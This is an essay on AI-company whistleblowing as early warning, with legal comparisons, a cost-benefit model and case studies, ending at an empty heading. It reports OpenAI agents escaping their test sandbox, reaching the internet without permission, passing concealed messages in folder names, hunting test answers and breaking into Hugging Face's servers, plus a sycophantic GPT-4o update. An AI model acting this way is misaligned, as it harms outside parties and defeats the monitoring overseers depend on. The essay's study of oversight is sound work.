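# Whistleblowers as early warning for AI incidents, with lessons from aviation, healthcare and finance

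## How a warning travels from an insider to someone who can act

Whistleblowing is the reporting of wrongdoing or danger in an organisation to someone who may be able to stop it. Most researchers use the definition in *Organizational Dissidence* (Near and Miceli, 1985), in which current or former members of an organisation disclose "illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices" under their employer's control to people or bodies that may be able to do something about them. Near and Miceli added that the whistleblower lacks the authority to stop the practice. A head of safety may be able to cancel a dangerous product launch, but employees without that authority have to persuade someone else to act.

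For safety work, a definition of whistleblowing that centres on wrongdoing needs to include danger as well, because a company can create a serious risk without breaking any law. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) gives the example of a company that releases an AI model without following the protocol in its own safety policy.

An insider is an employee, former employee, contractor or invited tester who knows things about an organisation that the public does not. Insiders are often the first to learn of a threat to the public, as the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019) notes in its opening. The directive sets minimum standards of whistleblower protection for member states. Its protection extends to shareholders, board members, volunteers, trainees, suppliers' staff, and job applicants who learn something during recruitment. It covers these people because an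 organisation can hurt those who rely on it for pay, contracts or references in a way it cannot hurt a passer-by who complains.

Writers on computer security also use "insider" in a hostile sense. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) uses "insider threats" to mean employees or contractors whose privileged access would let them steal, misuse or sabotage a model. A whistleblower may have the same access as a thief, so the locks and download monitors a company installs against theft also limit what an honest employee can show to outsiders.

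Retaliation is any punishment for a report, such as dismissal. The European Union also lists withheld promotion, a bad reference, blacklisting across an industry and referral to a psychiatrist. If a report is a protected disclosure, the law forbids the employer to punish the person who made it. In Britain, according to the Civil Aviation Authority's *CAA whistleblowing policy*, an honest report qualifies only if the person making it is a worker who reasonably believes that it is in the public interest and that it shows a kind of problem listed in the law. The list includes crimes, breaches of legal duty and risks to health or safety, so a report of a danger can qualify even if nobody has broken a rule.

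### Frontier AI companies and AI incidents

A frontier AI company develops the most capable general-purpose AI models. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes these as large systems that developers train on vast datasets and reuse across many applications. Before a company offers such a model to customers, its staff and sometimes invited outsiders test it, and its engineers may already be using it in their work.

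Some of what insiders learn reaches the state or the public through documents that the company writes. Under SB 53, a California law of September 2025, certain developers must publish a report before they make a new frontier model available to third parties. They must also send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state and report critical safety incidents, according to a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown, *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). An insider may be the only person able to notice if one of those documents is wrong or incomplete.

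The OECD's *Name it to tame it* defines an "AI incident" narrowly, as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to actual harm. It calls an event that is only potentially harmful an "AI hazard". A broader definition is more practical for studying warnings, and it counts any event in which an AI system causes harm or acts outside its permitted limits as an incident. Under this definition, a model that breaks out of its test environment but damages nothing has caused an incident. It has also caused a near miss, an event that could have done harm but did not.

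### Three destinations

A whistleblower can report to the employer, a public authority or the public. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025), which argues for a dedicated US law, uses this division. European law also uses it and calls the three channels internal reporting, external reporting and public disclosure.

Most whistleblowers report inside their organisation. An internal channel is any route for raising a concern at work, such as a manager, a hotline or a board committee, and European law requires every private firm with 50 or more workers to have one. Its great advantage is speed, because the people who run a system can check a claim about it and change the system without first learning how it works. Wilson and colleagues add that companies have a reason to act early, since correcting a problem internally avoids the financial loss and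 reputational damage of a public disclosure. But the report may also go to the person whose decision caused the danger.

A public authority, such as a safety regulator, does not have that conflict of interest and may have the power to order a change. But it has to understand the problem first, and Wilson and colleagues point to a shortage of qualified technical staff in US government agencies. Legal systems differ on whether people should go to their employer before an authority. The Civil Aviation Authority tells would-be whistleblowers to raise the matter with the organisation first. The European directive lets them go straight to the authority, but requires governments to encourage internal reporting where it can work and the person sees no risk of retaliation.

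The public route includes journalists, social media, elected officials, campaign groups and trade unions. It can create pressure where the employer and the authorities have done nothing. It also carries the most conditions, because a public disclosure can spread trade secrets or, for AI, a working method for misusing a model. The bill Wilson and colleagues want would protect reports to the employer and to government, but keep the public disclosure of trade secrets illegal. They quote an AI employee from an anonymous survey who thought journalists might be the most effective people to tell about an urgent concern, but who would have preferred "more direct and structured channels if they existed".

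A warning may go to more than one of these destinations in turn, and each attempt takes time. Near and Miceli observed that some whistleblowers complain inside the organisation, see no suitable action and start the process again in public.

### Reporting an error and reporting an employer

An aircraft mechanic who tells his airline that he left a panel unfastened last night is making an error report. If he tells the regulator that the airline signs off inspections nobody carried out, he is a whistleblower. People often confuse the two because both reveal hidden safety information, but they put the reporter in very different positions, so the systems that serve them differ too.

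People who report their own errors may fear blame, so an employer that wants the information has to protect them from it. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014), on safety reports in civil aviation, makes prevention the sole objective of reporting. It rules out using the reports to attribute blame or liability, and names are kept out of the databases. It also requires a "just culture", in which staff are not punished for acts in keeping with their experience and training, but can be for gross negligence or wilful violations. This is a form of limited immunity, which protects people who report their own unintended errors under stated conditions. Hospitals face the same problem. According to the World Health Organization's *Patient Safety Incident Reporting and Learning Systems* (2020), staff will report if they are protected from blame, take part in the follow-up and can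 see that risks to patients are falling.

An employer's promise of limited immunity does little to protect a whistleblower who is accusing that employer. Protection has to come from outside, usually from a law against retaliation, and whoever receives the report has to be independent of the people it names. The European Union guarantees those people a presumption of innocence and a chance to be heard, so an investigator needs evidence that can withstand a challenge and often has to go back to the whistleblower with questions. For that reason, whistleblowing systems tend to keep names confidential rather than delete them, as an error database would. The Civil Aviation Authority accepts anonymous reports but warns that they may be harder to investigate.

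Error-reporting systems need many reports, and analysts who look for patterns in them, because a single pilot misreading a dial means little, while a hundred similar reports point to a badly placed dial. A whistleblower's report, by contrast, may be the only one of its kind.

British aviation has separate routes for safety reports and whistleblowing, and the Civil Aviation Authority's *Safety reporting guidance for aviation employees* explains when to use each. Staff normally send a safety report to their employer, but they can send it directly to the regulator if they doubt the employer will handle it properly. The whistleblower route is for reporting deliberate wrongdoing or a workplace where people are afraid to file safety reports. Anyone who feels unable to approach either the employer or the regulator can report confidentially to CHIRP, an independent charity.

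An AI company needs a whistleblower hotline as well as an error-reporting system, because an error-reporting system would not help an engineer who thinks the leadership is hiding a problem. The company would still miss most near misses if it had only the hotline, since few people call a hotline to report their own mistakes.

### Five links in a chain

Near and Miceli described whistleblowing as a process of four decisions. An observer decides whether an activity is wrongful and whether to report it. The organisation then decides whether to halt the activity and whether to punish the observer. The review *Structures and practices of whistleblowing in healthcare* describes a similar process, in which people deliberate for a long time between their first suspicion and any report.

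A safety warning's path can be divided into five stages: noticing the danger, deciding to speak up, reporting it, protecting the whistleblower and responding. Reporting is a separate stage because a good warning can fail if it goes to the wrong recipient. Protection comes before response because the investigator may need the whistleblower's help for weeks.

In an invented case, a tester at a frontier AI company is examining a model one week before its launch. The model is supposed to work only inside a sealed test computer, but in a few of several hundred runs it gets onto the company's network.

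A warning can fail before anyone gives it, because the insider may not notice the problem. If a tester receives only a summary score, the bad runs are hidden in the average or look like a fault in the test equipment. Staff are usually better placed than outsiders to notice hazards. *Corporate whistleblower system and workplace safety performance*, a study of industrial safety, describes hazards in high-risk industries as specialised, concealed and changing, and so hard to detect from outside. Staff lose that advantage if they never see the raw logs.

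An insider who reads the logs and understands them may still keep quiet because she assumes somebody senior already knows, or because her shares in the company vest next month.

An insider who decides to speak has to find someone who can act on her warning. A manager who has promised others a launch date may file her finding under known issues. A regulator might answer that the company has broken no law and that the matter is outside its powers.

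Suppose she reaches the board's safety committee instead. The next morning the company suspends her account while it looks into how she obtained the logs. She can no longer reproduce the result for the committee, and two colleagues who saw the same thing decide not to mention it.

Even if the company does not retaliate against the insider, the committee that receives her warning may meet only once a month, or may be able to advise on a launch but not delay it. The model could then launch on schedule even though the committee had received an accurate warning.

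A warning has to pass every link, so moderate weakness at each one makes the whole chain very weak. If each of the five links held 80 percent of the time, independently of the others, only about a third of warnings would get through (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Perfect protection would repair one link and raise the share to about 41 percent. The links are not really independent, because people who trust the protection are more willing to speak. If perfect protection also raised the chance that an insider decides to speak from 80 to 90 percent, the share would reach 46 percent. These numbers are hypothetical, but the arithmetic is a reason to be wary of any single remedy.

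Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, reached a similar position by studying cases from 1978 to 2020 across 15 industries. They recommend combining financial rewards, legal protection, anonymous reporting, advice for people who are still deciding whether to report, and enough staff and money to handle the reports. Because all 30 people blew the whistle, the cases cannot include warnings that failed at the first two links, when nobody noticed the problem or nobody spoke.

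### When a warning is early

An early warning is a report that arrives while someone can still prevent or reduce the harm. Much whistleblower law is mainly meant to support enforcement instead. The European Union's whistleblower directive describes reports as a source of information for the "detection, investigation and prosecution" of breaches, and a prosecution can succeed years after the damage. But the directive also covers breaches that have not yet happened and are very likely to.

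Whether a warning is early depends more on how much harm it can still prevent than on the launch date. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, so a report a month after launch may still prevent most of the damage. But if the company has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), nobody can recall the copies, and a report even one day after publication may be too late.

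The warning has to pass through all five links before the launch, which in the example is seven days away. Under the European Union's whistleblower directive, an employer may take seven days just to acknowledge a report, and then three months to tell the whistleblower what it has done or plans to do. A public authority also has three months, or six in justified cases. These are maximums, and a good recipient could act within the hour, but a whistleblower who waited for them to expire before going public would still be waiting long after the launch. The directive lets people go straight to the public if they have reasonable grounds to believe that a breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, for instance because the damage would be irreversible. But this exception applies only to breaches of the European rules that the directive covers, and a dangerous model may not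 involve such a breach.

European aviation has shorter deadlines. Under EU rules, pilots, maintenance staff and air traffic controllers must normally report a significant safety event within 72 hours of learning of it, and their organisation then has another 72 hours to inform the authority. The two steps can take six days, which would leave the tester's regulator one day to act.

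## What insiders can see before an AI incident

The tester in the invented case had seven days to get a warning through. Whether real insiders get that much time, and know enough to use it, depends on four claims that supporters of AI whistleblower protection tend to run together:

1. The information that matters is inside the company.
2. It exists before the harm.
3. At least some insiders understand what it means.
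4. Someone can still act on it.

If all four are true, insiders could help prevent harm that outsiders could not foresee, but better legal protection will not produce an early warning if any is false.

Ganz and Koch (2026), in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, base their argument mainly on employees' inside information. They write that employees can detect risks much better than a regulator could, because AI develops quickly and few people outside the companies understand the technology or the culture. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, also say that employees see AI's risks first. Both pieces are advocacy, and Karl Koch, who co-wrote them, runs the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit that supports insiders at AI companies. Neither piece tests whether insiders recognise a danger in time, which only cases can show.

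### What outsiders cannot see

US law lets AI companies keep much of this information private. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) explains that no general rule requires a developer to disclose dangerous model behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm. A company that sees something alarming in a test may have no clear duty to tell the public unless the event involves a data breach, investors, consumers or a specially regulated industry. The EU's AI Act is stricter. Fortune (2026) reports that it requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents within 15 days, and the most severe within two. These deadlines start only once there is an incident to report.

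A case that came to light in September 2026 suggests how long a company can keep such knowledge to itself. OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks on their own using software tools) had been leaving messages for one another on public websites, including a German wiki, while doing ordinary web searches. Mowshowitz (2026) infers in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* that OpenAI knew about this before its agents broke into another company in July, partly because someone had visited the wiki from OpenAI's internet addresses just before the activity stopped. OpenAI told the public only after outside researchers published the story.

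The researchers found the messages without an insider's help, so their success is also a counterexample to the claim about inside information. This was possible because the agents had written on the open internet. Outsiders have no comparable view of a private test network, so the claim is strongest for what happens during training and testing.

Some figures on how much insiders notice come from fraud. Ganz and Koch, citing a 2018 article by Katyal in the *UCLA Law Review*, credit whistleblower protections with surfacing 40 percent of fraud in other industries, against 16.5 percent for internal audits, even though auditors look for irregularities for a living. These can only be shares of the fraud that somebody found, and nobody knows how much stayed hidden. The figures also don't measure timing, since a tip that exposes three years of false invoices counts as a success even if the money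 has gone. The 40 percent therefore supports the claim that insiders know things, but it is little evidence of whether they speak before the harm.

### Five days at Uber

On 13 March 2018 Robbie Miller, a testing-operations manager in Uber's self-driving car unit, emailed seven executives and lawyers, including the unit's head and its vice-president of software. The Information, a technology news site, published the email that December. Miller wrote that the test cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage", usually because of the backup driver or the technology. He also complained that Uber did not train backup drivers properly and kept some who made repeated mistakes. *Email reveals Uber execs were aware of safety issues before fatal crash* (SiliconANGLE, 2018) quotes a passage saying that a car was damaged "nearly every other day" in February.

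Five days after the email, one of Uber's cars killed Elaine Herzberg, a 49-year-old pedestrian, in Tempe, Arizona.

All four claims hold fairly well here. People inside the company knew about the damage, a manager understood what it meant, and he told the people who ran the programme. The Information checked his claims with current and former employees, according to *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager* (Corbett, 2018). Miller also proposed putting a second person back in each car, according to *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (Leftlane News, 2018). Five days may have been too short to hire and train enough people, but Uber could have parked the cars in the meantime. It halted its tests after the death, according to *Uber Reportedly Warned of Self-Driving Car Crashes Before April Fatality* (Sherman,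 2018).

Nobody can know whether a second person would have saved Herzberg. Miller had described a pattern of accidents but could not have said which car would hit someone, or when. Most safety warnings are similarly inexact, but an executive who learns that a car is damaged every other day has enough information to order a pause.

The case favours the argument because a dented car is easy to recognise as a problem, while a chatbot's faults can be much harder to identify.

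### The testers' unease about GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. Before launching a model, OpenAI runs formal tests and also has experienced staff talk to the model and judge how it behaves. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that some of these staff had said before the launch that this one "felt" slightly off.

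However, the formal tests looked good, and the small number of users who had tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back a model because of a few people's impressions. It chose to launch, which it has since called "the wrong call". The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce it. On Monday the company began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

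OpenAI gives no date for the testers' comments, so the exact lead time is unknown. But the comments came before the launch, and the company had time to act on them because it could have delayed the update.

OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but nobody explicitly flagged it during the hands-on testing. Some of the testers were more concerned about the model's tone and style, and nobody connected their vague complaint to the known risk. The launch process also had no test for sycophancy, so the company had no measurement to weigh against the good results.

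Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* treats the testers' comments as a sign that OpenAI released the update prematurely, and OpenAI largely agrees. But a tester would probably have had little to tell a regulator in mid-April, because no law had been broken and nobody had measured or named the fault. Unease of this kind can probably only work as a warning inside the company, where colleagues know the tester's record and can run more tests the same afternoon. OpenAI has promised to make that easier by blocking launches over bad model behaviour even when the evidence is only a matter of judgement and the user trials look good.

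### Six weeks of signals before the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack. The agents got out of their sealed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. They ran their own code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's August technical report. Many of the agents were looking for answers to the test.

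The intrusion into Hugging Face's systems began on 11 July. OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble well before then:

| Date (2026) | What staff saw | What happened next | Days before 11 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July security response did not know that the message board existed | About 46 |
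| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to agents using the message board and moving through the network | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop | 14 |
| 5 July | Responders found that someone had taken administrator control of an internal server | They took the server offline and blocked the known way in; tests resumed on 7 July | 6 |

The server was Artifactory, which supplied software packages to the test machines. Agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart were leaving files there for others to find. In the earliest note, on 12 May, an agent asked for a missing data file. The security team accidentally wiped the messages when it rebuilt the server in July. By 8 July the agents were exchanging messages again, this time hiding them in folder names, and were back on the internet.

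The information existed more than six weeks before the harm, but different people held different parts of it. The team that saw the message board in May and the staff on call in June each knew something that the leaders responding on 5 July needed. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI writes that it did not yet understand what the message board and the internet access meant for containment, and that it is still reviewing its response. It accepts that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, Sabin (2026) writes more bluntly that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

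Months before the break-in, at least two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to warn that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing, according to a *New York Times* investigation republished as Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). The executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. The *Times* saw the messages. The employees say the company added no safeguards.

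OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company takes every safety concern seriously and has dedicated channels for reporting them, according to *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (Yang, 2026), a Chinese summary of the investigation. But the two employees had already reached the top executives, so having dedicated channels does not answer their complaint.

According to the *Times*, the emails were about weak monitoring. There is no public record of an employee predicting that agents would attack another company. The warning was still nearly right, because OpenAI has since concluded that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the agents' behaviour as unsafe. It had switched many of these off for the test to measure the models' full abilities.

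Much of this history depends on OpenAI's own account. The evaluator METR and the non-profit Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour independently, but Redwood Research notes that they did not see OpenAI's report before publication and that checking its claims was outside their task. They also believe that the redactions in their own report removed important information. Outsiders therefore cannot easily check how widely people shared the team's observation in May, or why they did not pass it on further.

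The three cases are fairly encouraging about whether anyone could still act. Uber had five days, and OpenAI had up to six weeks in one case and an unstated period before launch in the other. Each time, people with the authority to stop had at least part of the warning but lacked a strong enough reason to accept a delay. If executives refuse to delay, an insider needs someone else who can order them to. Ganz and Koch consider an agency with the power to act as important as legal protection for whistleblowers.

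### The AI Whistleblower Initiative's 22 cases

A larger set of cases gives some idea of what AI insiders usually report. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) reviewed more than 70 whistleblowing cases related to AI safety and published 22 of them. Six involve named people, and in the other 16, insiders spoke to journalists anonymously. AIWI worked from public sources and invited the people it featured to comment, but did not ask the companies for their side. Every case was already public, so the collection leaves out any warning that a company quietly acted on.

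The six named people are Daniel Kokotajlo of OpenAI, Frances Haugen of Facebook, Jack Poulson and Timnit Gebru of Google, Lukasz Krupski of Tesla and Shane Jones of Microsoft. AIWI found that in these cases people raised concerns internally before going outside the company, and that some change at the company followed every time. That change could be limited. Jones warned that Microsoft's image generator could produce violent and sexualised pictures, and Microsoft updated certain safety features but never withdrew the product. Warnings that changed nothing are also less likely to become well known and be included in a collection like this.

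Six of the anonymous cases involve OpenAI and five involve xAI, the maker of the Grok chatbot. AIWI sees recurring themes, including cuts to safety teams and testing, failures to protect children, and government or military use that outpaces internal oversight. Some companies also tried to deter disclosure. In one case, OpenAI's security team used a special version of ChatGPT, with access to staff messages and email, to work out who could have leaked information to the press.

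AIWI does not count how many of the warnings concerned a danger that had not yet caused harm. Its descriptions allow a rough tally for 11 of the 22, namely the six named cases and five anonymous ones that it picked out as a sample. Four of the 11 clearly looked ahead:

- Poulson objected to a censored search engine that Google was still building for China, and his campaign contributed to its cancellation.
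- Kokotajlo left OpenAI and joined other current and former staff in asking for a right to warn the public about advanced AI.
- Insiders at OpenAI disclosed in April 2025 that the company had cut safety tests of its flagship models from months to days.
- Engineers at Anthropic were worried about a Pentagon request to lift restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

Most of the others concerned harm or misconduct already under way. Haugen disclosed documents showing that Facebook knew its products were harmful, and xAI's contractors reported that Grok was producing child sexual abuse material. Two of the named cases are hard to classify. Krupski raised safety concerns at Tesla after an incident he had helped prevent, and Gebru's dispute with Google was over research on AI's risks. There are too few cases for the proportion to mean much, but it suggests that insiders often disclose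 problems that already exist.

The insiders who disclosed the shorter tests also said that in an earlier six-month test period, some dangerous capabilities had emerged only after two months. A test lasting a few days could easily miss them, and the company would then have no alarming results for an insider to report. Information about a danger exists before the harm only if someone has spent enough time looking for it.

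### Warnings that did not come true

The Uber and Hugging Face stories both became public because something went wrong and journalists then asked who had known. This approach finds the warnings that came true and misses the rest. Beri and Baker's 30 cases do not correct for this. Efrati reports that another manager in Uber's self-driving unit later wrote a 1,500-word email to the chief executive, urging that "something has to be said before a disaster befalls us". The manager complained that after five years and about $2.5 billion, the car could not go more than half a mile without a problem. A fair test of insiders' foresight would have to include that email and all similar warnings, whether or not an incident followed.

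Suppose that employees send a company's leaders 200 serious warnings a year, and that the company has two incidents, each preceded by one of those warnings. A researcher who studies the incidents will find that insiders foresaw both, while a manager who reviews all the warnings will find that only 1 percent came before an incident.

Investigating warnings can be worthwhile even if only 1 percent of them are correct. Suppose an incident costs $50 million and investigating a correct warning would prevent it half the time. Investigating each warning then saves an average of $250,000 (0.01 × 0.5 × $50 million), which easily covers a $20,000 check. Stopping work after every warning, at a cost of $1 million each time, would lose far more than it saved. The selection problem is therefore a good reason not to treat every warning as proof, but it does little to weaken the case for investigating them.

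The public record also omits both false alarms and disasters that a warning prevented, and nobody knows which group is larger. If Uber had parked its cars on 14 March and Herzberg had lived, Miller's email might have looked overcautious, and probably nobody outside Uber would have read it. Ganz and Koch want the authorities that receive reports to publish anonymised figures on how many arrive and what comes of them. Companies would have to keep similar records of internal warnings, since all the warnings before the Uber, GPT-4o and Hugging Face incidents were internal.

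### Dangers that are hard to recognise

The figures on fraud probably overstate how often insiders will recognise a new kind of technical danger. A bookkeeper who enters an invented sale knows it is invented, but the GPT-4o testers did not have that kind of certainty.

The Hugging Face investigation found an example of a fact whose meaning was clear only after the incident. The hacking test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. During the incident, 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Staff could have counted the unsolved tasks at any time, but they could not have predicted from the count that agents stuck on a problem would look for the answer on another company's servers.

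Other evidence was in the company's records, but no one knew about it. During the attack, one agent described it in its written reasoning as "arguably unauthorized". OpenAI published that line after reviewing the logs. With so many agents working at once, staff cannot read everything they write, so an insider can only report what a monitoring tool has flagged to someone.

Still, a new danger often first appears as an ordinary breach of a rule. In May, agents were using the internet without permission, and anyone could recognise that as a fault without knowing why the agents did it. Insiders will find such faults easier to recognise and explain to others if the company has written down in advance what a model must never do in a test.

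Experts who see the same evidence may also disagree about it. The staff on call on 27 June knew about the message board and judged that the test could continue. With GPT-4o, the testers' impressions conflicted with the measurements. A regulator who heard from only one side could easily be misled. But the people deciding on a launch should know that their experts are divided, and they can take an inexpensive precaution before the disagreement is settled. The disagreement is not always technical. As far as the *Times* reports, the executives who answered the two worried employees pointed to the release schedule. Employees who dissent may also be punished. *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026) reports that three employees whom OpenAI fired in October 2026 say it punished them for being outspoken about safety, which the company disputes.

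Whistleblowing cannot help with incidents that surprise everyone, but insiders can sometimes see warning signs without being able to predict the specific attack, as they did before the Hugging Face break-in. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face announced the attack, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. Three days later, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible. They had exploited previously unknown flaws in Artifactory, so no employee could have described the attack in advance. But staff had already seen agents get onto the internet without permission in May, and two employees had told executives that the monitoring was too weak. Together, these signs were enough to justify a pause, even though nobody knew which flaw the agents would use next or whose servers they would reach.

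## Why insiders stay silent

At least two OpenAI employees warned executives about weak monitoring months before the Hugging Face break-in. Nobody knows how many of their colleagues had the same worry and said nothing. People who say nothing leave no emails for a journalist to find, so most of the evidence about silence comes from people who eventually spoke and could describe what had nearly stopped them.

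### Weighing a report

A simple model of the decision compares what an insider expects to gain and lose. She reports a danger when

*pB* + *R* > *qL* + *C*

On the left, *p* is the chance that someone acts on the report, *B* is the most she would give up to be sure of preventing the harm, and *R* is any reward she expects. On the right, *q* is the chance of retaliation, *L* is the loss it would bring, and *C* is the social cost, such as colleagues who stop talking to her. *B*, *R*, *L* and *C* are in dollars.

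Suppose an engineer at a frontier AI company has $2 million in company shares and would lose them all if the company retaliated against her for reporting a problem. If she sees a 60 percent chance of retaliation, her expected loss is $1.2 million (0.6 × $2 million). Suppose also that she would pay $300,000 to avoid the social consequences of reporting, that there is no reward, and that she sees a 30 percent chance of anyone acting on her report. Her total expected loss is then $1.5 million, so she will report only if preventing the harm is worth more than $5 million to her ($1.5 million ÷ 0.3), or two and a half times the value of her shares.

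| What she believes | *p* | *q* | Expected cost (*qL* + *C*) | *B* must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.30 | 0.60 | $1.5 million | $5 million |
| Action is twice as likely | 0.60 | 0.60 | $1.5 million | $2.5 million |
| Retaliation is half as likely | 0.30 | 0.30 | $0.9 million | $3 million |
| Both of these changes | 0.60 | 0.30 | $0.9 million | $1.5 million |
| No risk of retaliation, but almost no chance of action | 0.05 | 0 | $0.3 million | $6 million |

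Without a reward, doubling *p* always halves the value that *B* must exceed. Halving *q* lowers that value by less than half, because the social cost remains. In the last row, she faces no risk of retaliation but is still less likely to report than at the start, because she thinks nobody would listen.

Strictly, *p* is the difference her own report makes. Suppose she thinks there is an even chance that a colleague who read the same logs will report them, and that a second report would add nothing. Her report then matters only half the time, and *B* must exceed $10 million. The colleague may reason the same way, and then neither reports.

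Both probabilities are the insider's own estimates, so even an excellent company hotline will not affect her decision if she has never heard of it.

The model is more useful for comparing remedies than for predicting who will speak up. It implies that anyone who reports despite great personal harm had a high *B*, so no single case could prove it wrong. It also leaves out the harm insiders may suffer from keeping quiet, which may include years of guilt.

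### Thirty people who spoke

Beri and Baker's 30 cases give rough values for several of these terms. They drew the cases at random from two lists of notable whistleblowers, one on Wikipedia and one from the Government Accountability Project, a US organisation that supports whistleblowers. They excluded cases from before 1970. They typically spent 90 to 180 minutes on each case, reading interviews, news reports and academic work, and filled in 58 fields about the person, the organisation, the wrongdoing and the report. Many of their results are ranges because the sources often lacked the relevant information. They calculated the low end by assuming that none of the unclear cases had the feature in question, and the high end by assuming that all of them did.

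| Term | What Beri and Baker recorded | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|---|
| *B* | A moral motive | At least 87% |
| *R* | A financial motive | 27% |
| *p* | Doubt that anyone would act | 40–83% |
| *q* | Retaliation | 57–67% |
| *L* | Harm to the whistleblower's career | 43–57% |
| *C* | Social pressure against reporting | 47–77% |

The most common forms of retaliation were harassment and unjust dismissal, and at least four of the 30 people received death threats. Social pressure deterred people about as often as fear of retaliation did (43–83 percent), so *C* deserves more attention than its place at the end of the formula suggests. Concern about damaging the organisation was rare, at 7 percent.

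The finding about moral motives is open to doubt, since whistleblowers look better if they seem selfless. Beri and Baker tried to correct for this by comparing several people's accounts of each case, and they also found that at least a third of the whistleblowers had a grudge. But the model gives another reason to expect principled whistleblowers. If reporting does great harm to the person who reports and brings no reward, people with an ordinary level of concern stay quiet, and those who do report are unusually principled. The 87 percent figure may therefore reflect how much whistleblowers stand to lose.

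Whistleblowers can also have moral motives when they stand to gain money. Kesselheim and colleagues (2010), whose results Beri and Baker cite, studied 26 people who had reported pharmaceutical companies through qui tam lawsuits, in which a private person sues on the government's behalf for a share of the money recovered. Their main motives were integrity, justice and altruism. Half reported stress-related health problems, such as panic attacks and insomnia. An insider is unlikely to fully foresee such harm, and a court cannot undo it.

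At least two-thirds of the 30 whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing, but the wrongdoing lasted a median of three years in the 19 cases where it was continuous and had a known end date. Some of that time passed before the whistleblower noticed anything, and some after the first report. Half of the whistleblowers first reported inside the organisation, but at least 83 percent had gone outside it by their last report, which suggests that many first attempts failed. An AI company may have far less time. OpenAI had about six weeks before the Hugging Face break-in.

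As Beri and Baker acknowledge, the sample is biased towards reports that succeeded and became famous. It also leaves out people who stayed silent, so the fears in the table are ones that people overcame. Beri and Baker tried to compensate by noting what they could find about colleagues who had kept quiet, but the information was too sparse to publish.

The retaliation figure may be too high for ordinary reports, because a dramatic punishment helps make a case famous. Also, only four of the 30 sought anonymity, and a company has more trouble punishing someone it cannot identify. But an engineer deciding whether to report has probably heard of the same famous cases, so her estimate of *q* may be close to 0.6 even if the true figure at her company is much lower.

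### Doubts about the danger and the response

The AI Whistleblower Initiative has surveyed AI staff about some of these beliefs. Its founder, Karl Koch, described results in The Cognitive Revolution's interview *The AI Whistleblower Initiative* while the survey was still running. About half of the respondents had little confidence that they could judge whether something they saw was a serious risk. None was confident that the government would understand a report or act on it. More than 90 percent could not name an organisation that supports whistleblowers, and 55 percent did not know about the whistleblowing policy their company says it has.

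Koch gave percentages without saying how many people had answered, so the 100 percent who doubted the government could be a dozen people or several hundred. AIWI also recruited many of the respondents through its own contacts, who may be more worried than the average employee. The results are a useful list of reasons for silence but weak evidence of how common each reason is.

Uncertainty about the danger lowers the left side of the inequality, just as doubt about the response does. If the engineer thinks there is only an even chance that the danger is real, *B* must again exceed $10 million. One respondent, in Koch's paraphrase, feared turning a minor issue into a major crisis. A false alarm would also use up credibility that an insider might need later. Company secrecy makes the uncertainty harder to resolve, because the obvious way to check a worry is to ask a colleague. Nathan Labenz,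 who conducted the interview, recalled a former OpenAI employee saying that he often couldn't tell the person at the next desk what he was working on.

Engineers elsewhere describe a similar lack of influence. The University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026) reports on interviews with AI and software engineers in technology, finance, chip manufacturing and research. The engineers readily identified risks such as unfair automated decisions, and many could name safeguards they wanted, but they lacked the authority to introduce them and their employers rewarded speed. Alessia Vlasceanu, who led the research, said that raising concerns at these workplaces "costs you professionally". The study did not focus on frontier AI companies, where safety teams may have more influence.

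OpenAI invited Labenz to test GPT-4 before its release, and he came to think the testing project was too small and the early safety measures ineffective. He knew of no organisation that could advise him, so he asked friends in AI safety and then took his concerns to OpenAI's board. By his account, OpenAI dismissed him from the testing programme for doing so.

Invited testers can lose access to the model, and with it the chance to find further problems, even though they have no salary or shares at stake. Koch saw the same difficulty for the independent firms that evaluate AI models, because a developer can refuse to work with them again. He was also unsure whether those firms may use the developers' internal reporting channels.

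### Equity and OpenAI's exit agreements

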